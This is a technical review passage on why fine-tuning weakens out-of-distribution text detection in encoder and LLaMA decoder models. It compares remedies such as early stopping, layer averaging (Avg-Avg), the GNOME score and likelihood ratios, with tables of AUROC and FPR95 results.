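Tests before and after fine-tuning show that a model gets worse at detecting text from other domains, but they don't show which change inside the model is responsible. To find the cause, researchers have tracked detection during training, measured what the hidden states lose, and tried to prevent that loss. Most of the remedies they tested reduced accuracy, took more computing time or made the model worse at detecting unseen classes.

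### Detection over ten epochs

Uppaal and colleagues measured detection after each of ten epochs of fine-tuning. In one run, they continued RoBERTa's pretraining on the newsgroup posts (task-adaptive pretraining) before fine-tuning it to classify them. With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC for detecting RTE texts fell from 0.955 after one epoch to 0.919 after ten, while classification accuracy rose from 80.7% to 86.1%.

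The table shows the same trend for ordinary fine-tuning, along with the opposite trend for unseen news categories. Epoch 0 is the pretrained model.

| ID and OOD data | Epoch | ID accuracy | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, RTE | 0 | – | 0% | 0% |
| | 1 | 79.1% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| | 3 | 84.0% | 22.9% | 34.4% |
| | 10 | 85.8% | 28.5% | 41.0% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 0 | – | 0.4% | 21.0% |
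| | 1 | 93.8% | 25.4% | 43.2% |
| | 3 | 93.7% | 34.4% | 53.9% |
| | 10 | 93.9% | 61.8% | 74.1% |
| Known and unseen news | 0 | – | 93.9% | 84.5% |
| | 1 | 74.5% | 62.6% | 48.1% |
| | 3 | 84.2% | 54.7% | 44.6% |
| | 10 | 89.0% | 47.9% | 48.9% |

On newsgroups, more than three quarters of the decline in detection happens in the first epoch of fine-tuning. On IMDB, detection keeps getting worse long after accuracy has stopped improving.

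The timing only partly fits an explanation based on neural collapse. In the first epoch, the texts of each class moved apart instead of together. The later epochs fit better. In the IMDB run with a supervised contrastive loss, the average angle between a text and its class mean shrank from 19.2 degrees after one epoch to 4.2 degrees after ten, while FPR95 rose from 38.1% to 80.0%.

Whether detection declines also depends on the score used. Between the first and tenth epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 0.757 to 0.833 on RTE and from 0.699 to 0.781 on SST-2. It stayed below the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance throughout, but its rise means that further training did not make unfamiliar texts look more familiar by every measure.

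### Early stopping

Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise between accuracy and detection. The trade-off varies by task. On IMDB, stopping after one epoch instead of ten would reduce FPR95 by 36.4 points and accuracy by only 0.1. On newsgroups, stopping after three epochs would reduce FPR95 by 5.6 points and accuracy by 1.8. These figures come from single runs, so small differences between epochs may be noise.

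For unseen news categories, stopping after one epoch would raise the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance by almost 15 points. The kNN score would lose little because nearly all of its improvement comes in the first epoch, but it does worse than Mahalanobis distance on both domain-shift pairs.

Early stopping cannot undo the damage that the first epoch of fine-tuning does to detection. Choosing the stopping point by accuracy is not enough either, since Chen and colleagues did so and their fine-tuned models still did badly under domain shift.

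### What the hidden states lose

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning removes general linguistic information that the classification task does not need. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and examined successive checkpoints with probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a sentence from the model's hidden state, while the model stays fixed. One probe predicted the sentence's length, and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Each probe used 100,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples.

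As fine-tuning continued, accuracy on SST-2 rose, but both probes became less accurate, and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell along with their accuracy. The researchers saw similar trends on their other domain-shift datasets.

This is a correlation, and probe accuracy, detection and cluster tightness would move together even if none of them affected the others, because all three change during training. Sentence length is a special case because IMDB reviews are much longer than SST-2 sentences. A hidden state that represents length poorly would make those reviews harder to detect, but would not explain failures on texts of similar length. The decline of the word-order probe suggests a broader loss of information, but does not show that the detector had been using word order.

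### Trying to preserve the pretrained features

If this loss of information harms detection, training methods that preserve the pretrained features should reduce the harm. Chen and colleagues tested three:

- RecAdam, an optimiser that penalises weights for moving away from their pretrained values.
- A learning rate ten times higher for the classification head than for the rest of the model.
- Training the head alone first, then fine-tuning the whole model.

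The last two address the same problem. A new head starts with random weights, so early updates can change the model beneath it to suit a head that is still mostly wrong. The table gives average FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance.

| Training | Domain shift | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| RecAdam | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| Higher learning rate for the head | 76.2% | 31.6% |
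| Head first, then whole model | 60.3% | 41.6% |
| No fine-tuning | 29.9% | 70.7% |

All three methods improved detection under domain shift. Training the head first closed about 41% of the gap to the pretrained model, while the other two closed less than 10%. But training the head first was also the only method that made unseen classes harder to detect.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the probes because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect. It suggests that changes to the pretrained features cause at least part of the decline in detection. But the same methods may also limit how tightly the model clusters each class. Chen and colleagues did not report cluster tightness or probe accuracy for these models, so the experiment does not show how much of the decline comes from losing linguistic information and how much from collapse.

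Image research has the same ambiguity. Yang and colleagues (2026) found that as they fine-tuned a model on a single domain, its features used fewer directions and FPR95 tended to rise. They concluded that preserving the pretrained geometry requires an explicit training objective, and proposed one that uses a teacher model to guide training.

### Whether tight clusters are the cause

A margin-based loss, which Zhou, Liu and Chen proposed in 2021, provides a partial test because it rewards tight clusters directly. For a text with hidden state $h_i$, it adds two kinds of penalty to the usual classification loss:

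$$\|h_i-h_p\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\big(0,\ \xi-\|h_i-h_n\|^2\big).$$

Here $h_p$ belongs to a text of the same class, $h_n$ belongs to a text of another class, and $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the training batch. If every class shrinks to a point, the distances within classes and $\xi$ are all zero, so both penalties vanish and the loss is at its lowest.

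Chen and colleagues found that this margin loss made domain shift easier to detect, lowering average FPR95 from 81.0% to 51.7%. If tight clusters alone were responsible for poor detection, the loss should have made it harder. A supervised contrastive loss, which also draws the texts of a class together, left average FPR95 at 82.6%. The contrastive loss acts on vectors scaled to length one and the margin loss on unscaled vectors, which might explain the difference. The researchers did not measure how tight the clusters became with either loss, so the results are evidence against a simple link between tightness and failure but do not refute it.

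As a remedy, margin-based training barely reduces accuracy, but it improves detection on only some datasets. FPR95 fell from 91.3% to 32.6% with SST-2 as ID data and IMDB as OOD data, and from 47.8% to 4.7% with the roles reversed. It stayed near 97% with Wikipedia comments as ID data and tweets as OOD data, and rose from 1.1% to 11.1% on ROSTD's unfamiliar requests. Uppaal and colleagues tested contrastive training from the same 2021 paper, using newsgroup posts as ID data. FPR95 was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning for four of the seven OOD sets and higher for the other three.

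Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, continued RoBERTa's masked-word training on SST sentences without using their sentiment labels. With distances from all layers, AUROC on text from other sources rose from 0.998 to 0.999. The same treatment raised AUROC on CLINC150's unsupported requests from 0.786 to 0.801. Changing the weights therefore does not in itself harm detection, and training to separate a few classes is the more likely cause. But AUROC on the other sources was already almost perfect, and a detector that uses every layer could miss damage to the last one.

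In image classifiers, more collapse can accompany better detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two parts of a small vision transformer. Average detection error was very high in both, at 83.2% for the more collapsed part and 90.9% for the less collapsed part. The more collapsed part's features also transferred less well to new tasks. Many of the OOD images show unfamiliar kinds of object, so the result is more like the benefit of fine-tuning for unseen classes than its harm under domain shift.

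### Frozen models and small trained parts

Freezing the pretrained model and training only the head leaves the features unchanged. When Uppaal and colleagues tried this on newsgroup posts, accuracy reached only about 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. This may be partly because the opening marker's vector is weak before fine-tuning.

The loss in accuracy from freezing the model depends on the model and the task. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a probe on a frozen model was trained to tell AI-written text from human text with about 25 labelled examples per class. It scored 0.893 on text from AI generators absent from training, while a detector fully fine-tuned on about 30,000 examples scored 0.831. This shows that a frozen model can sometimes support an accurate classifier, though the test measures how well the classifier generalises, not how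 well it recognises unfamiliar inputs. *ReMaD* (2026) proposes using Mahalanobis distance on a frozen model for both classification and OOD detection, without a trained head.

A developer can also keep two models, using the fine-tuned one to classify and the pretrained one to detect unfamiliar text. This preserves classification accuracy but requires a second pass through a model, and unseen classes remain hard to detect. Features without fine-tuning had the same weakness in the 2025 image experiments by Yang and colleagues.

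Adapters are small trainable modules added to a frozen model. Like LoRA, they offer a middle course. The evidence on whether they protect detection is thin:

- *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) reports that parameter-efficient tuning improved detection and did not damage pretrained features. The methods it describes keep the image and text encoders frozen, so they had little opportunity to damage them.
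- Cho, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, compared full fine-tuning with adapters, LoRA and prefix-tuning on text. All three of their tasks were intent classification, so they provide little evidence about the sentiment and toxicity classifiers that fail most under domain shift.
- *LoRA-BAM* (2025) builds a detector from the LoRA layers of a small Qwen model fine-tuned on 100 medical questions. In one configuration it rejected more unfamiliar questions than Mahalanobis distance did, but it also rejected 64.4% of familiar test questions, against 6%. A fair comparison would hold the rate of false rejections equal.

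None of these results shows how LoRA affects the detection of domain shift in a text classifier. A direct test would repeat the comparison of pretrained and fine-tuned RoBERTa and add a version fine-tuned with LoRA.

### Using more layers and tokens

Fine-tuning may remove information from the last layer but leave it in earlier layers. A detector could then recover it from those layers without any change to the training.

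No single layer is best for every kind of unfamiliar text. Xu and colleagues tested each layer of untuned BERT and RoBERTa. The last layer was best for distinguishing film-review sentences from text from other sources. For detecting CLINC150's unsupported requests, BERT's best layer was the seventh when using the opening marker's vector and the first when using the average of the token vectors. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) similarly found that the best layer for detecting false statements by language models varied with the model and dataset, though it was always an intermediate one. For images, *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) selects and combines layers automatically, and reports that the benefit depends on the model's architecture.

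Xu and colleagues instead combine all twelve layers. They compute a squared Mahalanobis distance $M_\ell(x)$ from the overall mean of the ID data in each layer $\ell$, and score a text by a weighted sum:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} w_\ell\, M_\ell(x).$$

A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a single group of examples, chooses the weights from ID data alone. With RoBERTa, AUROC was 0.998 on text from other sources and 0.786 on CLINC150, compared with 0.898 and 0.599 for the best single layer. However, the single-layer detectors used raw hidden states instead of Mahalanobis distances, so the comparison changed both the number of layers and the detector's input. When the researchers used a Euclidean distance for each layer, AUROC was 0.995 on text from other sources and 0.569 on CLINC150. Combining layers therefore seems to explain most of the gain on text from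 other sources, while accounting for the spread of the data seems to explain the gain on CLINC150.

Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler method for fine-tuned models in 2022, called Avg-Avg, which averages the vectors of all tokens across all layers. Across their four ID datasets, with OOD texts from other tasks, it reduced FPR95 from 17.4% to 3.1%. Averaging only the last layer's tokens gave 14.8%, and averaging only the marker's vectors across layers gave 13.3%.

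The probes suggest why this works. Probe accuracy for sentence length was 48.6% with the marker's vector and 91.3% with Avg-Avg. Averaging only the last layer's tokens recovered some of the length information, but far less than Avg-Avg did. For swapped words, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 88.4%. Fine-tuning had therefore not erased this information from the whole model, although much of it was missing from the vector that detectors normally use.

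The method improved detection mostly under domain shift. With SST-2 as the in-distribution data, AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.976 on IMDB reviews and from 0.755 to 0.823 on customer reviews. On unseen news categories and CLINC150's unsupported requests, AUROC rose by less than 0.005. The method adds almost no computation because the model already computes every layer.

Averaging gives every token equal weight, which may waste information. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) replace the average with a learned attention step. They report that this reduced FPR95 from 27.8% to 4.7% on a summarisation benchmark, but only from 77.1% to 70.4% on a translation benchmark.

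Combining layers can also make detection worse. In Cho and colleagues' 2022 experiments with fine-tuned BERT, summing Mahalanobis distances across layers raised FPR95 from 56.2% to 60.5% on withheld Banking77 intents, though it reduced FPR95 from 20.3% to 11.5% when the known requests came from CLINC150 and the unfamiliar ones from SNIPS. Lower layers seem to help detect differences between sources but can add noise when texts differ only in meaning.

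Their own method, LaCL, trains the layers jointly. A small network compresses each layer's averaged token vector to 64 numbers and joins the results into one vector. A contrastive loss then draws requests with the same intent together, and a penalty discourages neighbouring layers from carrying the same information. In an ablation on withheld Banking77 intents, most of the gain came from the contrastive loss, which alone reduced FPR95 from 55.4% to 39.6%. Adding the two layer-related parts reduced it to 35.1%. LaCL requires retraining the classifier. All of its tests use short requests, so they do not show whether it prevents the decline in detection under domain shift.

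### Combining pretrained and fine-tuned distances

GNOME, the remedy that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. It computes a Mahalanobis distance in each, $m_{\text{pre}}$ and $m_{\text{ft}}$, standardises them and takes the average:

$$s_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m_{\text{pre}}(x)-\mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{m_{\text{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right).$$

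Each $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is the mean and standard deviation of that distance on held-out ID texts. A high value means unfamiliar text.

Suppose familiar texts have an average distance of 800 in the pretrained model, with a standard deviation of 50, and 900 in the fine-tuned model, with a standard deviation of 200. A book review sent to a film-review classifier has distances of 1,000 and 920. These are 4 and 0.1 standard deviations above average, so its score, the mean of the two, is 2.05. A text from an unseen class has distances of 825 and 1,500, which are 0.5 and 3 standard deviations above average, so it scores 1.75. If the two distances are independent and normally distributed for familiar texts, a threshold of about 1.16 accepts 95% of them, and the detector rejects both texts.

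Averaging the raw distances would miss the book review. Its average is 960, below the corresponding threshold of about 1,020, because the fine-tuned distances vary more, which hides the signal from the pretrained model.

Averaging also weakens signals that appear in only one model. If a text's distance is 2 standard deviations above average in the pretrained model and exactly average in the fine-tuned one, its score is 1. GNOME accepts this text, although a detector using only the pretrained distance would have rejected it.

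The table compares average FPR95 for RoBERTa.

| Score | Domain shift, same task | Unseen classes | Text from other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained distance | 29.9% | 70.7% | 17.9% |
| Fine-tuned distance | 81.0% | 33.9% | 32.3% |
| Fine-tuned distance, margin-based training | 51.7% | 37.6% | 24.0% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% | 13.0% |

GNOME performs close to the better of the two distances on each kind of shift, so a developer does not need to know in advance which kind to expect. But its FPR95 under domain shift varies widely. It was 0.04% and 8.2% on the two film-review pairs, where text length differs greatly, and 53.4% and 85.9% on the two toxicity pairs. With BERT instead of RoBERTa, the average FPR95 under domain shift was 65.4%.

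GNOME's improvement does not come merely from using two models. Adding the distances from two separately fine-tuned models gave an average FPR95 of 56.1% over the eight pairs of ID and OOD data in the first two columns, and adding those from five gave 55.4%, compared with 36.5% for GNOME. Without standardising, FPR95 rose by about seven points under domain shift but fell by about three on unseen classes.

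Combining the vectors themselves worked less well. When Chen and colleagues joined or averaged the pretrained and fine-tuned vectors before computing a distance, FPR95 on unseen classes rose by about 20 points. *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports better detection from combining the two kinds of features in image models, so the failure may be specific to text or to how Chen and colleagues combined the vectors.

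GNOME requires a second model in memory and a second pass for every text, which Avg-Avg may make unnecessary in some cases. The GNOME paper leaves Avg-Avg out of its main comparisons, but the two papers list the same baseline results for several tests, so their figures are comparable. With SST-2 as ID data and text from other tasks as OOD data, FPR95 was 10.7% for Avg-Avg and 26.0% for GNOME. Avg-Avg also had a higher AUROC on unseen news categories (0.838 against 0.755), while GNOME was slightly better at detecting IMDB reviews (1.000 against 0.976). Chen and colleagues did not test Avg-Avg on the toxicity pairs, where GNOME does worst.

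## Tests on large decoder models, frozen and fine-tuned

Fine-tuning small encoders improves detection of unseen classes but worsens detection under domain shift. Large decoders only partly follow this pattern. Without tuning, they detect text from other sources almost perfectly on the usual datasets, and the largest also detect many unseen classes. Whether tuning harms detection seems to depend on how the model learns the task. Most of the evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested Meta's first LLaMA models, with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters.

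### Frozen LLaMA models

To test domain shift, Liu and colleagues used newsgroup posts or SST-2's film-review sentences as ID data and other collections, such as image captions and trivia questions, as OOD data. To test unseen-class shift, they treated half of the intents in each of CLINC150's banking and travel domains as known. All scores use the last token's hidden state. The table gives AUROCs for frozen models, averaged over five seeds.

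| ID data | Score | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Mahalanobis | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| Newsgroups | Mahalanobis | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroups | Softmax confidence | 0.441 | 0.622 | 0.533 | 0.616 |
| Banking intents | Mahalanobis | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.951 |
| Banking intents | Cosine | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.956 |
| Travel intents | Mahalanobis | 0.895 | 0.942 | 0.926 | 0.959 |
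| Travel intents | Cosine | 0.887 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.976 |

Under domain shift, FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance never exceeded 0.7%. The newsgroup result is weak evidence because those posts are much longer than most of the OOD texts. SST-2 is a better test because several OOD collections contain sentences of similar length. On SST-2, the frozen 7B model had an FPR95 of 0%, compared with 15.2% for a frozen RoBERTa-large.

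On unseen banking intents, FPR95 fell from 56.8% at 7B to 25.5% at 65B, but it rose from 40.8% at 13B to 47.2% at 30B. With only one model of each size, it is hard to know whether size alone explains the improvement at 65B. Another frozen decoder, the untuned Llama 2 in the SCOPE experiments, did much worse on Banking77, where the 38 known intents made a new one much harder to distinguish.

Softmax confidence fails on frozen models because it uses the probability of the first token of each class name, and an untuned model often does not start its output with a class name.

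The Mahalanobis results for intents may understate how well the hidden states separate unseen intents from known ones. Liu and colleagues computed the reference statistics from the validation set, which has 20 queries per intent. Seven or eight known banking intents give at most 160 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so the estimated variance is zero in more than 3,900 directions. If they used a pseudo-inverse, the score excluded those directions, including any in which unseen intents differ from known ones.

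### Fine-tuning the model to write the label

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7B model to generate the name of the class. They placed each text $x$ in a short template that marks where the input ends and the output begins, and trained the model to maximise the probability of the label's tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

They trained only LoRA matrices in the attention steps. The table compares the 7B model before and after this training, using Mahalanobis distance.

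| ID data | Frozen AUROC | Frozen FPR95 | Tuned AUROC | Tuned FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.991 | 0% | 0.993 | 0.4% |
| Newsgroups | 0.997 | 0% | 0.995 | 0.3% |
| Banking intents | 0.896 | 56.8% | 0.958 | 23.1% |
| Travel intents | 0.895 | 68.0% | 0.980 | 4.5% |

After tuning, the 7B model thus detected unseen intents about as well as the frozen 65B model, and its performance under domain shift barely dropped. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored only 0.821 on the banking intents, below the frozen 7B model. When the known intents included questions about an account balance, RoBERTa also accepted most questions about bills as known. LLaMA usually distinguished the two, but still failed on a request for the balance on the user's bills.

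The comparison with RoBERTa is less informative about domain shift. The tuned RoBERTa figures come from Zhou, Liu and Chen's contrastive training, which harms detection less than ordinary fine-tuning on some datasets. With SST-2 as ID data, that model's AUROC was 0.969, against 0.971 for the frozen one. Differences between encoders and decoders are hard to see in such numbers, so a comparison within LLaMA is more useful.

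### Writing the label or adding a classification head

For SST-2, Liu and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B the way researchers usually train encoders, replacing the language-model head with a new classification head. For most of training, every detector did worse than it had with label generation, and the gap was largest for the distance-based detectors. Liu and colleagues attribute this to label generation continuing the pretraining task, so that the classes can form separate clusters without out-of-distribution text falling inside them.

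A closer look at the training signal makes this plausible. For either kind of head, the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,w_k,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct output and 0 otherwise. A new head starts with random weight vectors $w_k$, as *GenCLS++* (2025) notes in its own case for generating labels. The early updates therefore push hidden states in arbitrary directions. With label generation, the vectors for "positive" and "negative" already exist and the model already uses them to predict those words, so it may need to change less. The encoder experiments fit this account, because training the head first also reduced the harm to RoBERTa under domain shift.

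LoRA is a less likely explanation. Liu and colleagues describe only one set of tuning settings, so both runs presumably used LoRA. If so, LoRA alone doesn't prevent the harm.

Still, label generation may only delay the damage. Each review has one correct label, so the loss still favors mapping all positive reviews to similar vectors. Small transformers also collapse under next-token training when the next token is never ambiguous and training lasts long enough. Liu and colleagues observed that detection could decline again with further training, mainly for softmax confidence and the energy score.

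The result on SST-2 alone is not conclusive, because the frozen model was already almost perfect there. The experiment shows that label generation preserved a signal that was easy to detect, but doesn't test whether it would preserve a weaker one. SST-2 is still a sensible place to look for harm, since it has two classes and two-class encoders suffered most under domain shift. The toxicity datasets, on which even pretrained encoders struggled, would be a harder test. A classifier with many classes would show whether the choice of head also matters for unseen intents.

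### Anisotropy and the choice of distance

Cosine similarity did about as well as Mahalanobis distance on LLaMA, though it often does worse on encoders. Liu and colleagues attribute this to LLaMA's lower anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. They measured anisotropy as the average cosine between the last-layer vectors of different texts. On CLINC150 and its banking and travel parts, this average was between 0.47 and 0.55 for LLaMA-7B and about 0.999 for RoBERTa-large.

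A high average means that the vectors share a large common component. Mahalanobis distance is immune to it, because adding the same vector $c$ to every hidden state leaves $h - \mu_k$ and the covariance unchanged. Cosine similarity is not. Write a text's vector as $c+u$ and a class mean as $c+v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular to $c$ and much shorter. Then

$$\cos(c+u,\ c+v) \approx 1 - \frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\|c\|^2}.$$

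When all the vectors share a large common component, cosine similarity ranks texts almost exactly as Euclidean distance does. Suppose the class means are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The point $(3,0)$ has a cosine of 1 with the first mean, while $(1,1)$ has a cosine of only 0.71 with either. If every vector gains a third coordinate of 30, these cosines become 0.9978 and 0.9994, so the second point now scores as more familiar, as it does by Euclidean distance. The differences between cosines also become tiny, and a standard 16-bit floating-point number cannot represent steps smaller than about 0.0005 just below 1.

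The damage varies because Euclidean distance is a poor score when a few directions dominate the variance and a reasonable one when the variance is spread out. With SST-2 as ID data, frozen RoBERTa-large had an FPR95 of 41.4% with cosine and 15.2% with Mahalanobis distance. With newsgroup posts as ID data, it was 0.2% with both.

Liu and colleagues go too far in calling LLaMA's representations isotropic (evenly spread in all directions). Cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions average zero with a standard deviation of 0.016, so LLaMA's average of 0.47 is very far from isotropic. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) makes the same comparison with random vectors and finds several kinds of transformer well outside the isotropic range.

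Later decoders can also be as anisotropic as RoBERTa. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports average cosines of about 0.99 in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and the older OPT-6.7B on sentences in ten languages. The cosine drops sharply in the last two layers, so these middle-layer values don't contradict the LLaMA figures. But cosine similarity may not work for a detector that reads a middle layer. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports an average cosine of at least 0.74 in every layer of CodeLlama and at least 0.84 in every layer of Qwen2.5-Coder.

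The average cosine alone is a poor guide to which distance to use. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both had an average cosine of 0.99, but Holmström and colleagues found that covering 98% of the variance took 3,477 directions in OPT-6.7B and only two in Qwen3-8B. By the formula above, cosine similarity should still use most of the information in OPT's vectors but depend almost entirely on two directions in Qwen3's. This is a prediction, since neither work tests a detector on those layers.

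### One example per class and 8-bit weights

Cosine similarity has a practical advantage when data are scarce. Liu and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B with one example per class and gave the detector just as few reference texts. The table shows AUROCs for the tuned models.

| ID data | Mahalanobis, 1 example | Cosine, 1 example | Mahalanobis, 10 examples | Cosine, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.500 | 0.954 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
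| Newsgroups | 0.500 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Banking intents | 0.500 | 0.905 | 0.937 | 0.968 |
| Travel intents | 0.500 | 0.910 | 0.975 | 0.982 |

With one example per class, Mahalanobis distance failed completely because each example was its own class mean, which made the estimated covariance zero, as it is at exact collapse. Shrinkage would have avoided this failure. Cosine similarity needs only the class means. On SST-2, it detected text from other sources well even though the classifier was right only 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. It was less reliable on the intent data, where it accepted about half of the unseen intents at the usual threshold.

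Developers often store a large model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantisation. With SST-2 as ID data, 16-bit weights hardly affected the frozen 7B model. With 8-bit weights, AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.955 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.990 to 0.960 for cosine similarity. For Mahalanobis distance, this means the detector put 4.5% of ID-OOD pairs in the wrong order instead of 0.9%. Liu and colleagues tested only this pairing of model and ID data, so the effect on harder tasks is unknown.

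### The likelihood ratio

The main rival to geometry uses the probabilities that two models give to the text itself. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tune a model on ID texts without their labels and compare it with the pretrained version:

$$s_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{pre}}(x) - \log p_{\text{ft}}(x).$$

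A high score indicates unfamiliar text. The best possible score would be the ratio of the true in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) probabilities. The pretrained model stands in for the unknown OOD distribution, on the assumption that unfamiliar text is at least ordinary human language. FLatS applies the same idea to distances by subtracting the distance to Wikipedia.

The fine-tuned model's probability alone is not enough to detect unfamiliar text, because every extra token lowers it. When newsgroup posts were the ID data, short SST-2 sentences therefore almost always scored as more familiar than the posts. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 and for Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa, which is frozen in the two newsgroup rows and fine-tuned with labels in the others.

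| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood, 7B | Ratio, 7B | Ratio, 13B | Mahalanobis, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroups | IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| ROSTD | Unfamiliar requests | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | Two withheld intents | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | Unsupported requests | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.982 |

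Length also affects the ratio, though less crudely. If fine-tuning makes each token of a familiar text 10% more likely, the probability of an 8-token request roughly doubles, while that of a 289-token post rises by a factor of about 900 billion. Long familiar texts therefore have much higher ratios than short texts of any kind. The IMDB result is more persuasive than the SST-2 one because IMDB reviews are nearly as long as the posts.

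On CLINC150 the ratio does worse than Mahalanobis distance, with an FPR95 of 38.4% against 9.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more on CLINC150, which has 150 classes, than on SNIPS and ROSTD, which have far fewer. ROSTD's requests are just as short as CLINC150's, so text length doesn't explain the result. CLINC150's unsupported queries also share the style of the supported ones, so a model that learns only what requests look like has little basis for separating them.

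The assumption about ordinary language can also fail. On text messages, the 7B ratio detected spam with an AUROC of only 0.866, while the fine-tuned model's likelihood alone reached 0.960. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings, which are unlikely under both models. On the Enron emails, the ratio did better, with 0.991 against 0.721 for the likelihood. A developer without spam examples could not safely choose between the two scores.

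These results don't show whether the ratio works better than LLaMA's hidden states, because both do almost perfectly on newsgroups and the two teams used different parts of CLINC150. The ratio needs no labels, but it needs a model fine-tuned on the texts themselves and a pass through two models. A distance on a frozen model needs only one pass and no training.

### Newer decoders and embedding models

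The LLaMA models date from 2023, and later work has mostly tested frozen models. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) compared decoders that other researchers had adapted to produce text embeddings, first through masked-token prediction and then through supervised contrastive training. Most of their OOD texts come from unseen classes within the same collection. The table gives AUROCs for the final token's vector, averaged over 12 test sets and ten detectors.

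| Model | Masked-token training | Supervised contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.607 | 0.808 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.762 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.756 | 0.792 |

BERT's averaged token vectors scored 0.677, better than the first version of Llama 2, which is about twenty times as large. A larger model therefore doesn't always have a more useful geometry, and training on sentence meaning can matter more than size. OpenAI's largest embedding model in the test scored 0.777. On email spam, *TAD-Bench* (2025) found that the small encoder MiniLM did about as well as much larger models.

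The embeddings did badly when the unseen class differed only in sentiment. In a smaller comparison with positive film reviews as ID data, kNN on Mistral's embeddings had AUROCs of 0.547 on IMDB and 0.537 on SST-2. When Xiao and Fan prompted Mistral with 100 normal examples and asked it for an anomaly score, the AUROCs rose to 0.731 and 0.821. Embedding distances reflect every difference between texts, but a prompted model can focus on the relevant one if the examples make it obvious. Over all 12 test sets, however, prompting averaged 0.559 and kNN 0.792.

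In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) combined the two approaches on real customer queries. They prompted an untuned Mistral-7B to choose a supported intent, then used cosine similarity to compare the last prompt token's hidden state with those of the chosen intent's training examples. Compared with prompting alone, the share of unsupported queries caught rose from 37.6% to 78.2% on one dataset and from 20.5% to 95.0% on another. Accuracy on supported queries fell from 86.3% to 73.6% on the first and from 68.9% to 41.1% on the second. Without results at a fixed rate of false rejections, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better detection and how much from a stricter threshold.

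Frozen decoders can fail on subtler differences. With ordinary tweets as ID data and ironic ones as OOD data, Saghir got an AUROC of 0.435 from a distance based on changes between layers, although a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.614 with the same features. Across five models with up to 4 billion parameters and four tasks, 19 of 20 results were on the same side of 0.5 as the original model's, so the reversals are not specific to one model. *ELOQ* (2024) likewise reports that classifiers trained on the hidden states of Llama 3 and Mistral models did better than the models themselves, when asked directly, at recognising questions that a document cannot answer.

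Evidence on the strongest current models is missing, partly because their developers don't release the hidden states. For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, the available tests rely on prompts. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), for example, gives a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 a list of intents and an extra label for unsupported requests. A geometric test would first require choosing which vector represents the text, since the hidden state at the end of the prompt comes before the reasoning and the one before the answer also reflects that reasoning.

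## Tests on generated text, where there is no class label

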